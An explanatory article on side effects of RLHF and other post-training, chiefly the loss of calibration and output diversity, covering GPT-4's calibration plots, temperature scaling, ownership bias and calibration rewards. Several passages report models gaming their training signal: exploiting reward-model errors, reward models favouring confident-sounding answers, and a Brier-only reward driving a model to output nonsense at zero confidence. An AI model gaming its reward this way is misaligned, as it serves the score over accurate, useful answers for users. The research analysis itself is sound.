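# Side effects of RLHF that were reported but did not visibly change how developers train models

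## How RLHF works, and what would count as a change in practice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model first learns from a huge body of writing to predict which words come next, and nothing in that training aims at answering questions or following instructions. RLHF is the best known of the steps that then turn the model into an assistant. By 2023 it was a key part of training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

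Researchers, including some at the developers, reported that after RLHF a model's probabilities are less trustworthy and its answers less varied. A related problem is that the model learns to exploit errors in the score it is training on. As a safeguard, other researchers proposed using several scoring models and distrusting answers on which they disagree. These findings are public, but it is harder to find out what developers did about them.

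### From base model to assistant

Most later work starts from the recipe for InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model, meaning a model trained only to predict text. All training after this stage is called post-training.

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. SFT alone produces a model that behaves like an assistant, but writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one.

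So the contractors, about 40 of them, also ranked answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine of the model's answers in order, and OpenAI broke each ranking down into pairs. On these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

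P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, about 73% of judgements should favour A. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it so that the human-written examples had an average score of 0.

The reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. When they held some labellers out of training, the reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72% of the time and those of the held-out group just under 70%. Much higher accuracy would be surprising, given how often the labellers disagreed. Even so, the rest of the training process aims to maximise the reward model's score.

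The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model, now called the policy, writes answers to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, so nobody needs to read them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This worked very well by the standard OpenAI was aiming at. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

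### Why the training concentrates probability

A policy that chases the score alone will sooner or later find text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward whenever the policy gives an answer a higher probability than a reference model would. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. With x for the prompt, y for the answer, π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the training tries to maximise

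E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

where E stands for the average over prompts and answers, and the weight β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, a paper of 2026, gives the derivation in a few lines: differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of one answer, require that all the probabilities add up to one, and set the result to zero. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the old one, plus r/β, plus a constant. In other words,

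π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) there only to make the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

A made-up example shows what β does. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each half the probability, and answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time, which matches the share of judgements the reward model predicts would favour A. With β at 0.1, the odds become exp(10) to one, or about 22,000 to one, so the policy practically never gives B, even though more than a quarter of the judgements would favour it. At this lower β, even a score gap of 0.1, which could easily be an error in the reward model, makes the policy give A 73% of the time.

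At the limit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it for β going to zero, all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model supports. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state the corresponding theorem for training without any KL term: the policy gives the single best-scoring answer every time. (Their introduction blames mode collapse, the severe loss of variety in a model's answers, on "overly strong KL penalties". That has to be a slip, since their own theorem points the other way. A strong penalty holds the policy close to whatever variety the reference model has.)

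*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this exponential form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it. Developers could therefore have foreseen the loss of variety.

How severe collapse should be in practice is less settled. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty rules collapse out, because the best policy keeps some probability on every answer that the reference model allows. The proof is sound, but that probability can be very small, such as one in 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward itself. The KL term only counteracts that pressure, and it needs careful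 tuning to do so. When rewards only mark an answer valid or invalid, the formula predicts that equally valid answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, so variety among them should survive. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it often won't, because a real network cannot represent the ideal policy exactly. When β is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the reference, and the policies with the highest share tend to repeat a few safe answers. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't estimate how much variety a given training run will lose.

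The reference model in InstructGPT was the model after supervised fine-tuning, so a KL penalty of this kind cannot restore variety that the fine-tuning had already removed. A base model's probabilities are estimates of how often a piece of text would occur. The new probabilities are those estimates multiplied by a reward factor, and there is no general reason to expect the product to remain a good estimate of anything.

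### Training without a reward model, or without people

Many models now get their post-training in other ways. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can solve the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on that difference, so developers can fit the policy directly to pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It targets the same optimum as RLHF, so the same exponential tilt applies. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO imposes the KL constraint only at that optimum and not on the policy as it trains towards it,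 which they say is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

Another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, the rule scores an answer by checking whether the program passes its tests or the number matches the known solution. This leaves no learned score to exploit, but it still rewards some answers over others and so concentrates probability on the rewarded ones.

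Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, shows how much a current recipe can differ from the one of 2022. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe three stages for the version that reasons step by step: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, the team used 200,000 prompts and took the preferred answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a weak model of the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. They relied on the gap in ability between the two models instead of having anyone compare the answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, rules score the mathematics, code and instruction-following, and another language model grades the chat. The team also removed the KL penalty from this stage, "as a common practice", to allow less restricted updates, and they report that this led neither to over-optimisation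 nor to unstable training. They do not mention variety as a reason. In the formula, removing the penalty sets β to zero, although a real run stops long before it reaches the theoretical limit.

This makes the term RLHF misleading. A 2025 or 2026 paper that compares a base model with the finished assistant measures the effect of all the training in between, and human feedback may be a small part of that training or absent from it. Attributing a side effect to human feedback requires measurements after each stage. Outsiders can't make those measurements for most commercial models because companies don't release the intermediate versions. The Allen Institute released the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, which makes a stage-by-stage study of the diversity of its outputs possible.

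### Four levels of visible uptake

Whether a finding changed practice is a question about what happens inside companies, and outsiders have only documents to go on. The workable question is whether a developer's own documents show uptake, and there are four levels at which they might:

1. The developer acknowledges the effect. A sentence in a technical report will do, or one in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI's published plot of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training is an acknowledgement in this sense.
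2. The developer measures the effect routinely. This takes the same measure, or something close to it, in the reports or system cards of successive models. A single plot for a single model doesn't qualify.
3. The developer trains against the effect in a documented recipe. The recipe has to name the step, such as an extra term in the objective or a change in the data, and say what it is for. Open recipes like Olmo 3's are the best evidence here, because a reader can check the description against released code and data.
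4. The developer lets the effect block a release. The evidence would be a published threshold that a model has to meet, or an announcement that the developer held a model back for this reason. System cards and release policies are the places to look.

In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI reported a side effect of RLHF and changed its training to reduce it, which meets the standard for training against an effect. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and a test of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They mixed further training on ordinary text into the reinforcement learning, included the extra term in the published objective, and reported that it greatly reduced the drops in performance without making labellers like the answers any less. The models named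 InstructGPT include this change.

A training step can help with a problem its designers never had in mind, so its purpose matters as well as its effect. For example, Ouyang and colleagues give one reason for using the KL penalty, which is to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues write that it also maintains the diversity of the model's answers. A developer that used the penalty in 2022 was therefore protecting diversity to some degree, but its use alone is not evidence that the developer was responding to findings about diversity. Likewise, a developer that removed the penalty did not necessarily decide that diversity doesn't matter.

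### What silence can prove

The test's main weakness is that developers don't have to publish anything. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the company fine-tuned the model with RLHF, but cites the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as reasons to give no further details about, among other things, "dataset construction, training method, or similar". Readers can't tell from the report what β was, whether OpenAI used one reward model or several, or whether anyone tried to repair the loss of calibration that the report shows. If the report doesn't mention a remedy, OpenAI may never have tried it, may have tried it and dropped it, or may have used it to train GPT-4.

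Disclosure across the industry improved for a while after that and then fell back. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which include whether a company discloses all the stages of a model's development, the training objective of each stage, and the measured effect of its post-training mitigations. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies, but OpenAI and Meta, which were scored in both 2024 and 2025, lost 14 and 29 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release their models' weights but averaged 30, so releasing weights does not guarantee openness about the rest.

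A documented step is good evidence that a developer acted, but the strength of a missing step as evidence depends on how complete the documentation is. If a recipe as full as Olmo 3's lists its changes to the algorithm one by one and a remedy isn't among them, the team most likely didn't use it. The same omission from the GPT-4 report is almost no evidence. Unfortunately, the fullest recipe here comes from a non-profit whose largest model in the family has 32 billion parameters, while the companies behind the most widely used assistants disclose the least. It seems unlikely that these companies hadn't heard of the problems. Casper and colleagues, who proposed disclosure standards for RLHF in 2023, wrote that research and product teams already knew of many of its shortcomings, but that there was a lack of public work setting them out.

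## Lost calibration: what GPT-4's report showed and what causes it

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of it. Calibration means the same thing for a language model. Of all the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7, about 70% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

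This definition doesn't specify how to measure confidence. Researchers can use the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text, or a figure the model states in words, such as "90% sure". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so saying that it "lost its calibration" means little without specifying the measure.

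The usual summary is a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, compute it by cutting the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and grouping the answers by the interval their confidence falls into. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

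ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 but 80% are correct, a gap of 0.15. For the other 40, its average confidence is 0.65 and 60% are correct, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. This model is overconfident in both groups, but equal underconfidence would give the same ECE because the formula ignores the direction of the gap.

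A model can have a low ECE even if its confidences don't help users decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 0.7 to every answer has an ECE of zero. Many papers therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This model gets a Brier score of 0.21, while a model that attached 1 to all its correct answers and 0 to all its wrong ones would get 0.

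### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's evidence on GPT-4 is a pair of plots based on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and offers four options per question. For each question, OpenAI took the probability that the model assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D, rather than asking the model how sure it was. It grouped these probabilities by size and plotted how often the letters in each group were correct. The left-hand plot shows GPT-4 before post-training, and OpenAI calls this version "highly calibrated". The right-hand plot shows results on the same questions after post-training, which, according to the caption, "hurts calibration significantly".

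RLHF probably left GPT-4's knowledge intact. On the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tested, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model scored much higher after post-training. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have missed that the same training had made the model's probabilities worse.

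OpenAI does not say which stage of post-training worsened GPT-4's calibration. *Paper:《GPT-4 Technical Report》的翻译与解读*, a Chinese blog's annotated translation of the report, gives the titles of the two calibration plots as "model=pre-train" and "model=ppo". PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, so if the blog copied the titles correctly, the second model had gone through reinforcement learning. It had presumably gone through supervised fine-tuning first, but OpenAI shows no plot for the model between the two stages.

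OpenAI used extra safety prompts for RLHF and "rule-based reward models", which are GPT-4 classifiers that grade an answer against a written rubric. Both were meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and stop refusing harmless ones. OpenAI's account of its mitigations describes no similar step to improve calibration.

For its plots, OpenAI counted the probability of every option, including the three the model would not choose, which has a large effect on the ECE. Take a model that always puts 0.95 on one letter, splits the remaining 0.05 among the other three, and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.15 if only the chosen letter counts. Counting all four lowers the ECE to 0.075, because three quarters of the data are then unchosen letters, which have a confidence of about 0.017 and are correct about 6.7% of the time, a gap of only 0.05. It therefore makes little sense to compare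 ECEs from different papers without checking which options each one counted.

### What one temperature can repair

Anthropic had reported the same problem the year before, along with a simple fix. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied base models of up to 52 billion parameters, and found the large ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see the lettered options. The paper also describes a quick experiment on an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The assistant's probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on each of three evaluations.

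Temperature scaling works on the raw scores, called logits, that a language model computes for every possible next token. Normally the model turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. With temperature scaling, one first divides every logit z by a number T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T of 1 changes nothing. A larger T shrinks the differences between the logits, which flattens the probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of any two options becomes the old ratio raised to the power 1/T. The model in the last example gives its favourite letter 0.95 and each of the others about 0.017, so the odds between the favourite and any other letter are 57 to 1. With T at 2.5, they become 57 to the power 0.4, or about 5 to 1, and the favourite's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.63. The options stay in the same order, so the model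 still picks the same letter and its accuracy doesn't change. T is used only when someone reads off the confidence, so the assistant can keep writing its answers at whatever temperature it used before.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows when a single temperature change could undo the effect of RLHF. That policy multiplies each reference probability π₀ by exp(r/β) and then normalises. Suppose the reward mostly favoured answers that were already likely under the reference model, so that r/β came to 1.5 · log π₀. The new probability would then be proportional to π₀ to the power 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 would recover π₀ exactly. The temperature fix that Kadavath and colleagues found is what one would expect if Anthropic's training had mainly strengthened the model's existing preferences. They mention a similar result in earlier tests of gender bias, where Anthropic's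 RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

If the reward favours an answer for some other reason, temperature scaling cannot undo the change. For example, if the base model gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and post-training changed these to 0.1 and 0.9, a very high temperature would bring B down towards 0.5, but never below A. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

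A single temperature also fails when different kinds of question need different corrections. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested several corrections on Llama-2-Chat 70B, Meta's RLHF assistant, across seven tasks that ranged from logic puzzles to film reviews. One temperature for all tasks did fairly well, but the best value could differ a lot between tasks. Fitting a temperature for each task on five labelled examples was unreliable, because accuracy on five questions is a poor guide to accuracy on the rest. It worked better to choose, for each task, the temperature that brought the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's. This was the only method tested that improved on the raw confidences in all seven tasks. It requires access to the base model, and that model must be well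 calibrated on the task.

Temperature scaling works fairly well for multiple-choice questions, where someone with access to the logits can rescale a short list of options. It helps much less with an answer of several paragraphs. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show only unadjusted probabilities, so we don't know whether the damage was mostly sharpening, as in Anthropic's test.

### Does RLHF do the damage?

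The Anthropic and OpenAI tests both compare a base model with a finished assistant. Zhu and colleagues instead measured calibration after each stage of training, using LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model. They concluded that instruction fine-tuning made calibration worse and that RLHF added little further harm.

For the supervised stage, they compared two sets of instructions and answers. Alpaca has 52,000 pairs, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. Thousands of volunteers created OpenAssistant, and its single-turn English conversations provided 11,000 pairs. The team cut the sets to the same size to keep the comparison fair, then trained for three epochs (passes through the data). They measured calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

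Alpaca harmed calibration the most on all three, and the harm generally grew with each epoch. OpenAssistant did less harm. On MMLU, the model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one epoch of OpenAssistant, then got worse with further training. The team suspects that diversity explains the difference, since Alpaca's answers cluster around a few types. The training method also mattered. Some runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. With LoRA, the ECE often rose by only about 0.001 over successive epochs, while full fine-tuning made it visibly worse.

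The team then ran PPO for three epochs on a model already fine-tuned on Alpaca, and the ECE barely moved. This is weak evidence about RLHF at OpenAI or Anthropic. The reward model was trained on rankings from GPT-4, not humans, and answers could be at most 128 tokens long. The model was small and had already lost calibration before the reinforcement learning began. Most importantly, the PPO stage used LoRA, which had also kept the damage from supervised fine-tuning small, so LoRA may explain why PPO had so little effect. Zhu and colleagues list as a finding that RLHF helps to maintain calibration, but the experiment only supports the more careful wording in their results section, that RLHF "might not do further harm" to a model already trained on instructions.

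He et al. got a different result with other 7-billion-parameter models. They tested public versions of Llama at successive stages of training and found that the model's confidence on MMLU questions rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on preferences, whether or not accuracy also rose. If that is right, both stages contribute to the loss of calibration.

They also ran an experiment that shows how little it takes. When a model answers "(B)", it settles two things: that it will respond with a bracketed letter at all, and which letter to give. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two:

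P(answer) = P(answer | format) · P(format)

Assistants need to learn the answer format, ideally without any change in the probabilities of the letters. He et al. trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama to decide whether two Quora questions ask the same thing, and varied which part of the answer the training acted on. When it acted only on the opening bracket, the model learned the format and its calibration on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model at its best. When it acted on the letter, or on both bracket and letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU. The experiment used no reward and no comparisons between answers. Every training question had one correct letter with a target probability of 1, and the certainty the model learned on these easy questions carried over to much harder ones.

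(The base model "at its best" means with five worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, base models tend not to begin their reply with a letter at all, so every letter gets a low probability and the model looks underconfident. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar sensitivity: replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration significantly worse even in their largest base model. The good calibration of base models is real, but the questions have to be in the right form.)

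The bracket experiment suggests that developers could teach the format without changing the knowledge, but this only works where the two are in different tokens. He and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to separate them in open-ended answers, and they present the scheme as a proof of concept.

### Why predicting text produces calibration and chasing reward doesn't

Researchers at Apple have a theory of why base models should be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) Samples 50 answers to a question and groups them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The largest group's share of the samples is the model's confidence, and the model counts as right if that group matches the true answer. A model is semantically calibrated if, for instance, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions for which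 it holds 70% of the samples.

Base models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Consider a set of questions on which a model puts 0.7 on its favourite answer but is right only 60% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let there be one alternative, which gets the other 0.3 and is right the other 40% of the time. The average loss from the choice of answer is

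−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence to 0.6, the loss would fall to its minimum of about 0.673. Correcting miscalibration is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss, and a long training run on a huge amount of text should do so.

Now replace the loss with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its favourite with probability q, the average reward is

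0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This rises until q = 1, so the model does best by giving its favourite answer every time. Repeated sampling then shows a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. The reward in this example is perfectly accurate and involves no human judgement, so the overconfidence comes from the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty would stop the model short of certainty, while other pressures, such as reward models that score confident-sounding answers higher, can add to the overconfidence.

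The full argument of Nakkiran and colleagues has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof. First, they prove that a model is calibrated exactly when its loss can't be lowered by any adjustment from a certain family, which consists of rules such as "whenever the confidence is 70%, scale down every wording of the favourite answer". Second, they assume that a base model has already learned every such adjustment that is easy for it to learn. This is plausible, and they have partial support for it. Third, they argue that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. This prediction doesn't require the correct answer, only how likely the model is to end up saying, for example, "Paris". They prove a weaker version of this third step.

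Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. There is no reason to expect calibration after training by RLHF, DPO or verifiable rewards, since none of these minimises cross-entropy on real text. Calibration can also fail when a model reasons step by step before answering, because the model can't predict the result before it has done the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The models came from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, among others, and had between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models weren't, usually because they were overconfident. The researchers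 also tested the self-prediction condition by training small add-ons to guess the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. When the distribution was easy to guess, the model tended to be well calibrated, as expected from the theory.

The comparison that bears most directly on RLHF uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who attributed miscalibration to supervised fine-tuning and found the preference stage nearly harmless.

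The results may be compatible. Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, but in theory this produces calibration only on data like the training data. Answers generated from 175 seed tasks do not resemble MMLU, and training on them for three passes does not reward a model for staying calibrated on MMLU. The LLaMA-7B experiment fits this reading, since calibration suffered less with more varied data and got worse with repetition. If this reading is right, the harm from supervised fine-tuning depends on the data and the number of passes, so a careful developer could keep it small, whereas the harm from maximising reward comes from the objective itself. This explanation seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it at the scale of a commercial assistant, and the Mistral comparison covers only one family of models and one preference method.

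Nakkiran and colleagues claim in their abstract that RL instruction-tuning "systematically breaks" calibration. In the body of the paper, they write only that it can break calibration, and that their theory does not rule out a calibrated model after such training. Their evidence supports the weaker claim, because the 650 evaluations mostly compare base models with finished assistants and so have the same problem as the GPT-4 plots.

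Step-by-step reasoning also affects calibration. The base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned first. If 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is right. If this happens on almost every problem, the accuracy is close to 1. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set. Comparing a base model that answers immediately with an assistant that reasons first therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of reasoning, which has nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

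### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

The problem persists in recent open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters, as OpenAI did. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the fixed markers that distinguish the user's text from the assistant's, they ran each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once in the chat format. The ECEs were as follows.

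| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average ECE rose from 0.062 for the base models to 0.193 after post-training, and to 0.220 when the chat format was added, so post-training accounts for more than four fifths of the increase. Accuracy rose by a few percentage points over the same steps. Within each family, the larger model was better calibrated after post-training than the smaller one, but still clearly worse than its own base version. The families differed widely, with Gemma 3 4B ending up at nearly four times the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B. All six models went through some form of post-training,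 so its details evidently matter a good deal, though this comparison doesn't show which ones.

(The Gemma figure also raises a question about the method. A model that is right 58% of the time, as this one is, and always completely certain would have an ECE of about 0.42 if only its chosen letter counted, and about 0.21 if all four letters did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the second calculation, but a value of 0.42 is only possible with the first. Either way, the small Gemma must be close to certain about nearly everything it answers.)

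In their more surprising experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a post-trained model's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They showed the model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct and measured its confidence in three ways: from the probability of the word "true", from a percentage, and from a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

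Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Averaged over the six models, the difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for the stated percentage and 27 for the verbal scale. Their calibration was also worse, with ECEs higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. Because exactly one of the four options is correct, a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 135–243% for answers in the user's turn and 198–315% for answers in the assistant's turn. The researchers call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect.

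The researchers placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including three that the model would mostly not have chosen, so the bias comes from presenting an answer as the model's own. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that there was good reason for it, but this is a guess that the experiment doesn't test. The bias also appears outside multiple choice, in math problems with numerical answers and in an open-ended version of MMLU.

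Despite the paper's title, ownership bias adds to the problem but is not its main source. The totals for the user's answers were already far above 100%, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues name post-training as the root cause. The chat format also doesn't consistently hurt calibration. When they measured confidence through the probability of "true", three of the six post-trained models were better calibrated in the chat format than without it.

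Users can therefore paste an answer into a new user message and ask the model how confident it is in that answer, without retraining the model or accessing its logits. The same bias appeared in OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2, where moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's lowered stated confidence by 11 percentage points on the percentage scale and 22 on the verbal one.

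## Lost calibration: the remedies and what developers measure instead

Temperature scaling does not help most people who use an assistant, because they see its text but not its token probabilities. Much of the later work therefore deals with confidence stated in the text itself.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest remedy is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had assistants such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude give a probability along with each answer. On three sets of factual questions, these stated probabilities were typically better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Although post-training had damaged the calibration of the token probabilities, users could apparently get better confidence estimates by changing the prompt.

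A model's stated confidence is easily distorted. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed that it rises when an answer appears to be the model's own. Reinforcement learning can also make it uninformative. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) at Cohere's research arm trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers but not accurate confidence. Afterwards the model got 78.9% of the test problems right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.211, equal to the share it got wrong. The two are equal when a model claims to be certain every time.

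Finlay and colleagues also report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Training for correctness lowered the model's AUROC from 0.644 to 0.502, where 0.5 is chance level, while its ECE barely moved, from 0.208 to 0.211. A developer who tracked only the ECE would have missed that the stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

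A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on how confident the model says it is, so it does not train the model to state its confidence accurately. The rest of the training can still raise or lower the stated confidence.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

In RLHF, the reward model may push a model's stated confidence upwards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models favoured high stated confidence whether or not the answer was good. They proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model on extra comparisons so that it favours high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and compares each answer's score with a running average. It then adds to the reward for high confidence if the answer scores above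 the average and subtracts from it if the answer scores below.

Both methods reduced calibration error in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. However, they treat an answer as correct if people like it or the reward model scores it highly. To the extent that approval and correctness differ, the model learns to match its confidence to the chance that an answer will be approved, rather than the chance that it is correct.

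When a program can check the answer, training can score the confidence directly. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right and c the confidence it states. The Brier reward is the Brier score for a single answer with a minus sign in front, so the model gets −(1 − c)² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong. On average it gets

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on c. It is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With p at 0.6, the average score is −0.24 for stating 0.6, −0.33 for 0.9 and −0.40 for 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

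The second term is a problem because the model also chooses the answer, which gives it some control over p. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, which is higher than the −0.24 for an honest attempt. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Brier reward alone, and its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four of their datasets. A logarithmic reward, which is also proper, had the same result.

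Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the standard fix in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds 1 point for a correct answer. If the model states its true chance, the average reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so it always pays to give the answer most likely to be right, and nonsense earns nothing.

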